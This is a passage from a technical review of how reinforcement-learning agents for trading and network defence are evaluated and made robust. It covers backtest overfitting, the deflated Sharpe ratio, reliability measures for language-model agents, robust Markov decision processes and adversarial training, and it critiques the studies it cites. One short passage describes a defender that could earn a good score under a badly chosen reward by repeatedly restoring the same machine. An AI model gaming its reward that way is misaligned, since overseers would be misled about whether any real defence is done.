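| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio over 50 days | Over one year | Over five years | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
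|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The last column shows what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length (a backtest simulates a strategy on historical data). When someone tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data, the expected best ratio is 1, and the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is about 44%. Bailey and colleagues overstate this result when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 configurations is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless one with a ratio of 1.

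Researchers training an agent can easily run many trials without noticing. Twenty settings of the reward or the network size, with five random seeds each, make 100 trials. Because these trials resemble each other, they count as fewer than 100 independent ones, but still as far more than one. Held-out data don't solve the problem if the researcher tests all 100 agents on them and keeps the best, because the hold-out result doesn't show how many agents were tested. Researchers can instead commit publicly to a strategy before the test data exist. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on data from the next six months. This prevents researchers from choosing a strategy based on its test results, but those results are still subject to sampling error.

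Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, instead correct the reported figure for the number of trials and for returns that are not normal. The calculation first finds the ratio SR₀ that the best worthless strategy would be expected to reach. As *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) sets out, SR₀ is the expression in brackets above multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated ratio is then

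Φ((SR − SR₀)/standard error)

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability between 0 and 1, and the standard error includes the adjustments for skewness and kurtosis. Suppose the best of 100 strategies shows a ratio of 1.5 over five years, with normal returns and trials that vary only by chance. Treated as the only trial, 1.5 is 3.35 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a probability of 99.96%. The deflated version measures it against 1.13 instead, which leaves 0.82 standard errors and a probability of 79%. To reach 95%, the strategy would need a ratio of about 1.87.

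The deflated ratio is a strict test. It puts the strategy well short of the 95% mark, even though the best of 100 independent, worthless trials would exceed 1.5 in only about 4% of searches. The calculation also depends on an honest record of the number of trials and their results, which outsiders rarely have.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is also easy to misread. It is the probability of measuring a Sharpe ratio below the one observed if the true ratio were SR₀. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* describes it instead as the probability that the true ratio is positive. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing these two probabilities among five common errors. The difference can be large. If one strategy in twenty works, and a test passes 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't, fewer than half of the strategies that pass actually work.

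*Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter, describes another check on selection, the probability of backtest overfitting. The researcher cuts the history into blocks, picks the strategy that did best on half of them, and finds its rank on the other half. The probability is the share of all such splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the other half. It would be about 50% if the strategies were worthless, and the chapter gives 5% as the threshold for rejection. The method detects lucky choices, but it does not test whether a strategy survives a new regime, because the halves mix early and late blocks.

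### Seeds, baselines and rare failures

Results also depend on the random seed used in training, which fixes the agent's starting weights and the chance events of training. Two seeds can produce policies of very different quality from the same data. Hicks and colleagues consider several independent training runs and confidence intervals necessary for statistical validity. Running one trained defender through 1,000 episodes measures that defender's score precisely but doesn't show what a second training run would produce. With five seeds, a 95% interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so a handful of seeds can distinguish only methods that differ a lot. In trading, the Sharpe ratio's sampling error adds to this variation between seeds.

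Scores also need to be compared with a simple baseline. For a trading agent, that can be buying and holding the index, which costs almost nothing and beat every agent in Yang's study after adjusting for risk. A cyber defender should at least beat a policy of doing nothing, which can itself earn a positive score. With the typical rewards that Hicks and colleagues list, an idle defender collects 10 points over 100 steps for leaving the network alone. If an intruder takes four hosts and each loss deducts two points once, the idle defender still finishes with 2 points. A learned defender that scored 3 would look competent to anyone who had not made this comparison. A fixed playbook is a tougher baseline and closer to what a security team would otherwise use.

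Average scores can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose one defender scores −20 in every episode, while another scores −10 in 98 episodes out of 100 and −510 in the other two. Both average −20, but the second loses the network once in fifty episodes. A test of 30 episodes would miss this failure more than half the time, since 0.98³⁰ is about 0.55. Even 300 episodes without such a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that it happens in fewer than about 1% of episodes. A report should therefore include the worst results and how many episodes it took to find them, as trading reports include the maximum drawdown.

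Hicks and colleagues also want measures that don't depend on the reward, because an agent can maximise a badly chosen reward without defending anything. They suggest recording how often attackers reach each host, which kinds of attack succeed, and where the defender spends its actions. These records would make it easy to spot a defender that earns a good score by repeatedly restoring the same machine.

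### Reliability measures for language-model agents

A language-model agent can also behave differently on two attempts at the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that are meant to be separate from the average success rate, grouped under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

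| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one must edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and the like |
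| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate, up to 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher stated confidence |
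| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it did |

An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, so its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues' overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an agent that causes serious harm in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99 on safety, and averaging would hide the harm.

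The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, altered formats and injected faults. Afterwards it rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

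Over these two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and compliance improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. They coped well with faults and changed formats, but many remained sensitive to rewording. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for agents meant to place orders.

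The Brier score depends partly on ability. A calibrated agent that states the same confidence on every task scores 0.76 if it succeeds 60% of the time and about 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time. This tends to favour the newer, more accurate models, which makes the small gain in overall reliability even more striking. Outcome consistency is biased in the agents' favour. With five runs per task, an agent whose every attempt was a coin flip would still average 0.2.

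The good results on faults deserve more suspicion. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software then retries each faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the tests ran that way, only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reached the agent, affecting about one tool call in fifty. Near-perfect scores would then show little about how an agent handles a broken data feed.

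The study also tested only one agent design per benchmark and used another language model to judge safety violations. It left out deliberate attacks, so its robustness scores cover only accidents and ordinary variation and can't replace a security test.

### What cyber-defence environments should provide

A defender can pass every test in a simulator and still fail on a real network. Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, divide this sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated and the real network, including its users and attackers, and better virtual machines can narrow it. The modelling gap comes from how the designer turns the defence problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards, so better virtual machines don't affect it.

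To narrow the virtualisation gap, they call for attackers that vary their behaviour, switch strategies and adapt instead of following a fixed script. Simulated users should also be realistic, because otherwise a defender can learn to stop intruders by disrupting ordinary traffic. The network's layout should be easy to change, and designers should check a simple simulator's behaviour against real software. NASimEmu, for example, has the same interface for its simulator and emulator, so an agent can run in both.

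Workshop participants repeatedly raised the modelling error of "magic" observations, which is information that the simulator has but no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a flag showing for certain whether an intruder controls a host. An agent trained with such a flag learns a policy that depends on an input that doesn't exist in practice. Cyberwheel, another simulator, avoids this by building observations from existing detection tools. Designers can also make the opposite error, reducing observations to a few bits and withholding what a human analyst would see.

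Time needs similar attention because real networks don't operate in turns. Hicks and colleagues recommend variable durations and overlapping actions. If a simulator keeps turns, they want researchers to measure how much the policy depends on them. They also question fixed-length episodes, since an intruder may sit in a network for months before acting, and an agent trained on short episodes has no incentive to account for this.

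These recommendations rest mostly on experience. Hicks and colleagues did not measure how much each one would narrow the gap, and there are few examples of successful transfer. They cite a report of some success in moving a defender from PrimAITE, a British simulator, to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, but the transfer took a lot of engineering.

Rabanser and colleagues want designers of benchmarks for language-model agents to generate tasks from adjustable parameters, run each task several times and repeat the whole test at intervals as tools and data formats change. A security benchmark built this way could give each run new host names, services and alert formats, so that an agent couldn't succeed by finding a published solution online. The answer keys also need checking. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues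 kept only the other 26. On the cleaned set, agents were more accurate and better calibrated, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. But with only 26 tasks, a 70% success rate can have a standard error of nine percentage points, so only a large drop under changed conditions would be detectable.

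## Optimising for the worst plausible environment

A tester can run a finished policy in several environments and report its worst score. Worst-case optimisation makes that score the goal of training. The designer lists the environments considered plausible, and training searches for the policy with the highest worst score across them. Researchers call the list an uncertainty set and the result a robust policy.

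### From one decision to many

Suppose an agent can take a risky action that wins 2 with probability p and otherwise loses 1, or a safe action that always pays 0.2. The risky action is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. If p = 0.6, the risky action is worth 0.8, so the agent should take it. If the designer knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the risky action is worth 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 in the worst case, so the robust choice is the safe action. If the range narrows to 0.5–0.7, the worst case rises to 0.5 and the robust choice is the risky action.

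Only the lower end of the interval affects the choice, and the agent takes the safe action whenever that end is below 0.4. If p is 0.6, the safe action gives up 0.6 per decision, and if p is 0.3, it saves 0.3. If these were the only two possibilities, the safe action would be better on average only when p = 0.3 had a probability above two-thirds. The worst-case objective does not use these probabilities, which makes sense if nobody can estimate them but wastes useful information if somebody can.

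Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, extended this reasoning to long series of decisions. The journal version, Iyengar (2005), appeared in the same year as related work by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set U of possible transition probabilities P instead of a single P, and the objective becomes

max over π of [ min over P in U of E(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) ]

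The inner minimum ranges over whole environments, so in general one has to consider the probabilities in all states together. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes this as strongly NP-hard for general sets of environments, even convex ones, so no known method solves large cases in reasonable time.

Iyengar's way round this was an assumption called rectangularity. Each pair of state and action gets its own set U(s,a), and the worst case for one pair places no restriction on the others. It is as if an opponent, usually called nature, chose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The value V of a state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation

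V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s,a) of Σ P(s'|s,a)(r + γV(s')) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. To solve it, one starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the agent in the example faces the same choice at every step, with γ = 0.9 and p between 0.3 and 0.7, guesses that start at zero go 0.2, 0.38, 0.542 and so on up to 2. For an agent that knew p to be 0.6, the value would be 8.

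This method does not work for non-rectangular sets. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), no update for these sets shrinks the error in the same way.

### Environments that cannot exist

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by allowing combinations that no real environment could produce. Suppose the designer of a market maker thinks prices may trend slightly in either direction. Under rectangularity, the worst case is a market that falls whenever the market maker holds stock and rises whenever it has sold short, so it loses either way. If it holds stock about as often as it is short, a steady trend in either direction would cause it little loss on average. But it trains as if the market always moved against it, so it avoids inventory more than it needs to.

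*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example of the same problem within a single state. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action does the reverse. If p can be anything from 0 to 1 and can differ between the two actions, then in the worst case both actions are certain to lead to the bad state. But if both actions share the same p, an agent that chooses between them by flipping a coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is.

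Under a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state can still be linked. The Bellman method still works, but *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that every optimal policy may then be random. Grand-Clément remarks that random policies can be hard to explain to practitioners. A security team, for example, would probably find it hard to justify a random decision to take a department's file server offline.

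### A set shaped like market impact

A trader's own orders change the market in ways that designers can partly predict. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) illustrates this with a snapshot of the order book for Amazon shares from June 2012. A buyer of 100 shares would have paid $223.95 each, while a buyer of 1,000 would have used up the four cheapest price levels and part of the fifth, paying $224.21 on average. This effect is called market impact, and an agent trained on recorded prices never encounters it.

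Robust training can allow for it by adding a shift u to the recorded probabilities of the next state. The entries of u sum to zero, because probability only moves from one outcome to another, and a budget β limits their size. The usual set is a ball centred on zero, which contains the opposite of every shift it contains. A ball that allows for purchases raising the price must therefore also allow for purchases lowering it by the same amount. Ma and Huang replace the ball with an elliptic set, defined by

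‖u − u₁‖ + ‖u − u₂‖ + … ≤ β

where the points u₁, u₂, … are called foci. With a single focus at zero, this is the ball again. With two, the designer can place one at "no impact" and the other at the expected impact, so that the set stretches in the plausible direction only.

For example, the price after a purchase might rise one step, stay the same or fall one step, with recorded probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The purchase itself may move 0.10 of probability from the lower price to the higher one. If distance is the sum of absolute changes in probability, the smallest ball centred on the recorded probabilities that contains this shift lets the probability of the higher price range from 0.15 to 0.35. An ellipse can instead have its foci at no shift and at the full shift, with β limiting the sum of the distances to them. With β = 0.24, the range is 0.24 to 0.36.

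Whether the difference matters depends on which price is worse for the agent. If the higher price is worse, because the agent pays more, the two worst cases are nearly identical (0.35 and 0.36). If the lower price is worse, because it reduces the value of the shares just bought, the ball makes the agent train as though its own purchases pushed prices down. Ma and Huang acknowledge that their set can still produce too much caution, and argue only that a smaller set is less likely to do so.

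The worst case is the shift u that minimises the sum of u(s')V(s') over the next states. For this ball, it moves probability from the most valuable next state to the least valuable until the shift reaches its size limit. Ma and Huang derive formulas for several elliptic sets, in which the shift starts from the midpoint between the foci. Training then adds γ times the minimum to each value update and otherwise proceeds as usual, with no inner search. However, their formula for the two-focus set with absolute distances, the type used in the experiments, does not always give the minimum. In the example above, with the lower price as the worse outcome, the formula puts the probability of the higher price at 0.28, although the set allows 0.24.

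The agents trained on minute-by-minute data from May 2021 to May 2022, without market impact. They were then tested on data from June to December 2022, with market impact simulated from reconstructed order books. The table shows the Sharpe ratios.

| | Momentum rule | Non-robust agent | Ball | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | −0.95 | 1.74 | −0.28 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft | 1.10 | −1.75 | −0.82 | 1.20 |
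| S&P 500 fund | 1.69 | −1.64 | 0.17 | 1.60 |

The elliptic agent beat the other two learned agents on all three assets. Ma and Huang also claim that it always had the highest Sharpe ratio, but the simple momentum rule did slightly better on the index fund. As in Yang's test, each ratio has a standard error of about 1.4 because the data cover only half a year.

Their reported settings raise a bigger doubt. Both robust agents used β = 0.0001, which Ma and Huang chose from five values by performance in the training period. For the ball, this value allows at most 0.00005 of probability to shift, so the ball agent trained in practically the same environment as the non-robust one. Yet its annualised return on Meta was −5.7%, compared with 44.8% for the non-robust agent. Ma and Huang attribute this to excessive caution, but such a small set could hardly make an agent cautious, and random variation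 between training runs seems a more likely cause. They give no error bars on the grounds that the evaluation is deterministic, but that doesn't remove the randomness in training.

By contrast, the elliptic agent's foci had a built-in tilt of 0.1 towards a higher price after each purchase, which is a thousand times β. The agent's advantage, if real, may therefore come from a better central estimate of market impact, with the worst-case step adding little. Training another agent on that tilt alone, with no uncertainty set, would have tested this.

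A second experiment increased the volume of trade. Agents started with up to about $200 million in cash and allocated it among five funds. Ma and Huang measured the gap between final portfolio values with and without impact, divided by the starting cash. As volume grew, the gap rose sharply for the non-robust agent but stayed small for the elliptic one. An agent that never traded would have no gap, but inactivity doesn't explain this result, because the elliptic agent also earned higher returns. The comparison left out the ball, so we can't infer from it whether the shape of the set matters. Ma and Huang warn that their simulator may understate the impact of extreme volumes, because a very large order can set off other firms' momentum strategies.

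### Two controls on a cautious market maker

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, applied worst-case training to market making. Their agent chooses its bid, ask and order sizes once a minute. A group of neural networks predicts the distribution of the next minute's returns, order counts, spreads and similar data. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a certain distance of that prediction. The distance depends on how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and on how different the outcomes are that it moves between. Their version of this distance, named after the mathematician Sinkhorn, adds a term that spreads the moved probability over many outcomes.

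The first control, ε̄, sets how far the distribution may stray, i.e. how much uncertainty the designer admits. The second, δ, sets how widely the worst case spreads its probability, and Chen and colleagues interpret it as how cautiously the agent responds. Both enter the calculation of the worst case, which replaces the average payoff with

−λδ ln(average of e^(−payoff/λδ))

less a charge of λε̄, where the training adjusts the multiplier λ. This gives bad outcomes extra weight. For the risky action at p = 0.6, whose plain average is 0.8, the expression gives 0.43 when λδ is 3 and −0.16 when it is 1.

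In experiments by Chen and colleagues, changing δ from 0.1 to 1 altered the agent's quotes far more than changing ε̄ from 0.0001 to 4. They conclude that the response to uncertainty matters more than the amount of uncertainty allowed. This slightly overstates the result, because the two controls overlap. The tuned ε̄ equals the original radius plus a term that depends on δ, so changing δ while holding ε̄ constant also changes the original radius. They also find that raising δ doesn't always improve the agent's performance, since a very diffuse worst case may no longer be concentrated on the outcomes that matter.

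Agents were first trained in a simulated market calibrated to Apple shares, and then one feature was changed at a time. The robust agent below is the one with the best Sharpe ratio on validation data.

| Test market | Mean profit, non-robust | Mean profit, robust | Standard deviation, non-robust | Standard deviation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,885 | 1,845 | 49 | 39 |
| More volatile prices | 1,899 | 1,847 | 156 | 125 |
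| Fewer orders | 989 | 984 | 31 | 24 |
| Excess buyers | 2,644 | 2,649 | 156 | 93 |
| Excess sellers | 2,587 | 2,575 | 201 | 110 |
| Quotes fill less often | 429 | 384 | 16 | 11 |

Caution reduced profit by at most 3%, except when quotes filled less often. The robust agent had a smaller standard deviation in every market, but that doesn't mean it was always less sensitive to change. When prices became more volatile, the standard deviation roughly tripled for both agents, so the robust agent's was smaller only because it started smaller. The robust agent did cope better with one-sided order flow. An excess of sellers multiplied the non-robust agent's standard deviation by 4.1 and the robust agent's by 2.8, mainly because the robust agent ended the day with less than half as much inventory. It did this with slightly narrower quotes, although its quotes were about 8–10% wider in the unchanged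 and the more volatile markets.

Chen and colleagues then used historical data for four American shares. Apple and Tesla trade heavily, with 23 to 56 buy orders a minute on average, while Twilio has about six and the spice company McCormick fewer than three. Tesla is more volatile than Apple, and Twilio more than McCormick. For the 2019 results, training, validation and testing all used data from that year. For the 2020 results, the agents trained on 2019 data and were tested on 48 days from the start of March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. The table gives Sharpe ratios, with mean profit in brackets, for a non-robust agent and for robust agents selected on validation data by profit or by Sharpe ratio.

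| | Non-robust | Robust, selected by profit | Robust, selected by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple 2019 | 0.58 (197) | 1.52 (221) | 1.40 (175) |
| Tesla 2019 | 1.56 (3,298) | 1.39 (3,239) | 4.74 (693) |
| McCormick 2019 | −0.66 (−94) | −0.64 (−29) | −0.64 (−29) |
| Twilio 2019 | −0.03 (−10) | 0.32 (73) | 0.50 (54) |
| Apple 2020 | 1.87 (419) | 4.55 (468) | 5.52 (207) |
| Tesla 2020 | 1.57 (1,394) | 2.41 (1,547) | 3.95 (1,067) |
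| McCormick 2020 | −0.73 (−669) | −0.74 (−610) | −0.79 (−721) |
| Twilio 2020 | −0.08 (−74) | 0.43 (92) | −0.27 (−152) |

For the two liquid shares, the robust agents had the higher Sharpe ratio in seven of eight comparisons, but results for the illiquid pair were mixed. Chen and colleagues conclude that excessive robustness can reduce profit in illiquid markets, because an agent that quotes cautiously misses some of the few trades available. The 2020 results for Twilio fit this conclusion well. The robust agent selected by profit made money, but the one selected by Sharpe ratio lost about twice as much as the non-robust agent.

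Yet the agents selected by Sharpe ratio gave up more profit in the liquid shares, 79% for Tesla in 2019 and 51% for Apple in 2020. The ratio rose for these shares because risk fell by even more. On real data, the robust agents achieved this mostly by posting smaller orders. The Sharpe ratio can mislead when a strategy loses money. For McCormick in 2019, the robust agent cut the loss by 69%, but the ratio hardly moved because the standard deviation shrank almost as much. With only one share for each combination of liquidity and volatility, the effect of liquidity also can't be separated from other characteristics of these four companies.

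These tests used historical prices and order flow, but simulated whether the agent's quotes traded using a formula based only on their distance from the mid-price. Chen and colleagues note that their model leaves out competing market makers and better-informed traders, who tend to trade against a quote just before the price moves. Wide quotes protect against such traders, so the study may understate the value of caution.

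### Who sets the size

A robust policy is guaranteed to score at least its worst-case value in any environment in the set, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on the choice of set. If p is unknown but constant, data can help with that choice. Six wins in ten trials give a rough 95% interval for p with a lower end of 0.30, so the robust agent takes the safe action. Fifteen wins in 25 trials raise the lower end to 0.41, and the agent takes the risky action, which then has a worst-case value of 0.22. These intervals account only for sampling error. If the market enters a new regime next week, p may fall outside the interval however many trials the agent has seen.

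Ma and Huang chose the size of the uncertainty set that performed best on training data, and Chen and colleagues chose the best size from a grid using validation data. Neither trading study based the size on which environments were plausible. Their approach is a reasonable way to tune an agent, but it makes the size another setting that can overfit, and the worst-case guarantee loses its meaning if the set reflects past profits. The best size also changes with the market. For Apple with δ at 1, a larger ε̄ lowered the Sharpe ratio in 2019 and raised it in 2020, so a designer who tuned ε̄ on the calm market of 2019 would have chosen too little protection for the 2020 crisis.

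The guarantee does not cover environments outside the set. An agent that took the risky action because p was assumed to be at least 0.5 loses 0.1 per decision if p turns out to be 0.3. The simulated market in which quotes filled less often is a less obvious case. Chen and colleagues' set varies the incoming market data but not the rule that converts a quote into trades, so a change in that rule lies outside the set, except to the extent that lower order counts have a similar effect. In that market, robust training did not protect profit, which fell by 79% for the robust agent and 77% for the non-robust one. The robust agent's results still varied less.

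### Worst cases for a network defender

Both studies concern trading, and it is still unclear how well comparable methods would work in cyber defence. The trade-off would be similar. Hicks and colleagues' typical rewards deduct 2 points for losing a host and 1 for restoring one. If an alert that the defender leaves alone leads to a lost host with probability q, waiting loses 2q points on average, so restoring is better when q is above 0.5. A defender that estimates q at 0.3 should wait. A defender that plans for the worst case in an uncertainty set from 0.1 to 0.6 should restore every flagged host. If q is really 0.3, restoring after each of a hundred alerts loses 100 points, compared with an average of 60 for waiting, and interrupts users' access a hundred times.

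A set of this kind could have included the altered attacker that defeated the KEEP defender. Rectangularity may also be more realistic in cybersecurity than in markets, because an intelligent attacker can choose a different approach in each situation. But a rectangular set would let every exploit succeed at its highest plausible rate on every host at once, which overstates what most intruders can do.

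The mathematics fits network defence less well. The robust Bellman equation assumes that the agent knows the current state, whereas a defender has to infer which hosts the intruder controls. Networks also have many possible states, about 1.6 million for thirteen hosts that can each be clean, partly compromised or fully controlled. Ma and Huang kept their worst case manageable by shifting probability among only three prices. A defender's designer would similarly have to limit the uncertainty to a few quantities, such as exploit success rates and false-alarm rates, and attackers can look for whatever that list omits.

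McFadden and colleagues' two specialist defenders give a rough idea of how much performance can be lost by optimising for the worst case. A designer who cared only about that case would choose the specialist trained on Meander. If every intruder then behaved like B-line, that defender would score 60 points less per episode than the B-line specialist.

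## Training on many environments and against adaptive opponents

Worst-case optimisation calculates how much harm an environment could do and builds that into each step of training. A simpler approach is to train the agent in many environments. The designer can draw these at random, which is called domain randomisation. In adversarial training, a second learner chooses the environment or plays the attacker, and gains whatever the agent loses.

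### A new market for every episode

*SAiFE-gym* (Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues, 2026) randomises the training of an agent that supplies funds to an automated market maker, a blockchain program that trades with anyone at prices set by a formula. The agent picks a price range for its funds, earns fees on trades within that range, and pays a fixed cost each time it moves the funds.

Chionas and colleagues vary only the volatility of the outside market price, from 0.01 to 0.05, and the base rate at which orders arrive, from 300 to 600. All values in each range are equally likely. Before each batch of simulated episodes, the software draws several pairs of values and gives each pair an equal share of the episodes. Each pair stays fixed until its episodes end. Drawing more pairs covers the ranges better but gives the agent less experience of each. One policy trains on all the episodes to maximise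 its average reward.

The policy never observes volatility or arrival rate. It also has no memory, so it can't infer from earlier prices whether the market is calm or volatile, and must learn behaviour that is tolerable in both. Chionas and colleagues compare it with an agent trained only at the midpoint, testing both at 20 combinations of volatility and arrival rate, 11 of them outside the training ranges. They present the experiment as a demonstration of their simulator and draw no conclusion about how much randomisation helped.

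In security, designers randomise the network. According to *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), earlier studies varied the connections between a fixed number of machines, the number of machines, or the location of the attacker's target. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents by varying garbled text, temporary tool errors and irrelevant extra tools. It also describes adaptive versions that widen the range of conditions as the agent improves. Adding rivals gradually might have helped Fernández Vicente's market maker, which learned little because it faced seven from the beginning.

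### The training mix is an assumption

Suppose an agent may trade in a calm market or a volatile one, and training could produce any of three policies. Policy A scores 10 in the calm market and 0 in the volatile one, policy B scores 0 and 8, and policy C scores 6 and 5. A policy's regret in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score any of the three gets there.

| | Calm | Volatile | Average, 50% calm | Average, 90% calm | Worst score | Largest regret |
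|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | **9.0** | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 5 | **5.5** | 5.9 | **5** | **4** |

Training favours C when half the episodes are calm and half volatile, but when nine in ten are calm it favours A, which earns nothing in a volatile market. C has the best average only when calm markets are between 33% and 56% of episodes, a range about as narrow as the one in which the mixed-attacker defender led in MiniCAGE. Drawing environments with equal probability amounts to forecasting that each will occur equally often. Chionas and colleagues' agent, for example, meets a volatility near 0.05 as often as one near 0.03, though few real markets behave that way.

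The worst score and the largest regret don't depend on the mix, and here C does best on both. The two measures can rank policies differently when every policy does badly in one environment. If the agent might also face a crash in which all three policies score −20, their worst scores are equal, but C still has the smallest maximum regret because regret in the crash is zero for all three. The drawback of regret is that the designer has to know the best achievable score in each environment, which usually means training a specialist for each one.

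Some training methods also compromise between the average and the worst case. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) describes a hedging study in which Buehler and colleagues computed the loss on many small batches of simulated price paths and trained the policy on the worst of them. This gives bad conditions extra weight without letting any single one determine the result.

### Letting an opponent choose

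In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) turned the Avellaneda–Stoikov model into a game. An adversary sets the market's parameters, and its reward is the market maker's loss. They report that the market maker learned to avoid risk without an explicit penalty for holding inventory, and that it beat two conventionally trained agents in tests with and without the adversary. *Robust Market Making* (2025) later let the market maker choose not to quote.

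An adversary can find weaknesses that random sampling would seldom find, but training against it may cycle between policies. In the example above, the adversary responds to policy A by choosing the volatile market. The agent retrains and learns B, the adversary switches to the calm market, and the agent returns to A. The agent never learns C because C is not the best response to either market on its own.

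One solution is to train each side against the average of the other's past behaviour, which game theorists call fictitious play. When the history is split equally between the two markets, the agent's best reply is C. The adversary then chooses the volatile market, because C scores 5 there and 6 in the calm one. It keeps doing so until calm markets make up only a third of the history, at which point B does as well as C. In the long run, the agent's average policy plays C eight-ninths of the time and B the rest. That mixture scores 5.33 in both markets, so the adversary gains nothing by switching.

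In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market where orders arrive in bursts and trades move the price. One agent trained in a fixed market, a second on random draws of six parameters, and a third against an adversary that controlled three of the six (the price trend, the order rate and how quickly trading falls off as the agent's quotes move away from the market price). They scored each agent by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes in each of 19 test markets. The adversarially trained agent beat the randomly trained one in only nine of them. Yang and Xu attribute this to the adversary concentrating training on a few hostile markets, while random draws cover the possibilities more evenly. The comparison is also uneven because only the random draws included bursts of orders and price impact.

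The full results suggest another reason. The adversarially trained agent did better than the randomly trained one in all six markets with rising prices and worse in all five with falling prices. Short positions gain when prices fall, and the randomly trained agent ended its episodes about 1.5 units short on average, compared with 0.5 for the adversarially trained agent. At the price trends in most of these tests, holding a short position of 1.5 units throughout would gain or lose about 7, close to the observed changes of about 6 in the randomly trained agent's average profit. So the score of nine out of 19 depends heavily on how many rising and falling markets the test included.

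A fourth agent had a memory and trained against an adversary that controlled all six parameters. It beat the randomly trained agent in 18 markets and the other adversarially trained agent in all 19. Yang and Xu credit the memory, and they may be right, but they also changed the adversary and did not give the randomly trained agent a similar memory.

A more fundamental problem is that none of the four agents had learned the basic task well. The agent trained only in the standard market earned an average of 15 there, while the agent with memory earned 27, and specialized training should not produce so much worse a result. Under Yang and Xu's payoff formula, always quoting 0.67 on either side of the mid-price would earn roughly 60 to 70 in that market. The differences between the agents may therefore reflect how far training had progressed more than how robust the policies were.

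### An adversary that changes the economy

In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the adversary influence prices only indirectly, through economic indicators. They first train a generator of synthetic market data, using a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real data. The generator's inputs are a stretch of past market data, random noise and 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates, from the Federal Reserve's public database. The adversary shifts the indicators, and the generator turns the shifted values into market data. The adversary therefore has to find economic conditions under which the generated market hurts the trading agent.

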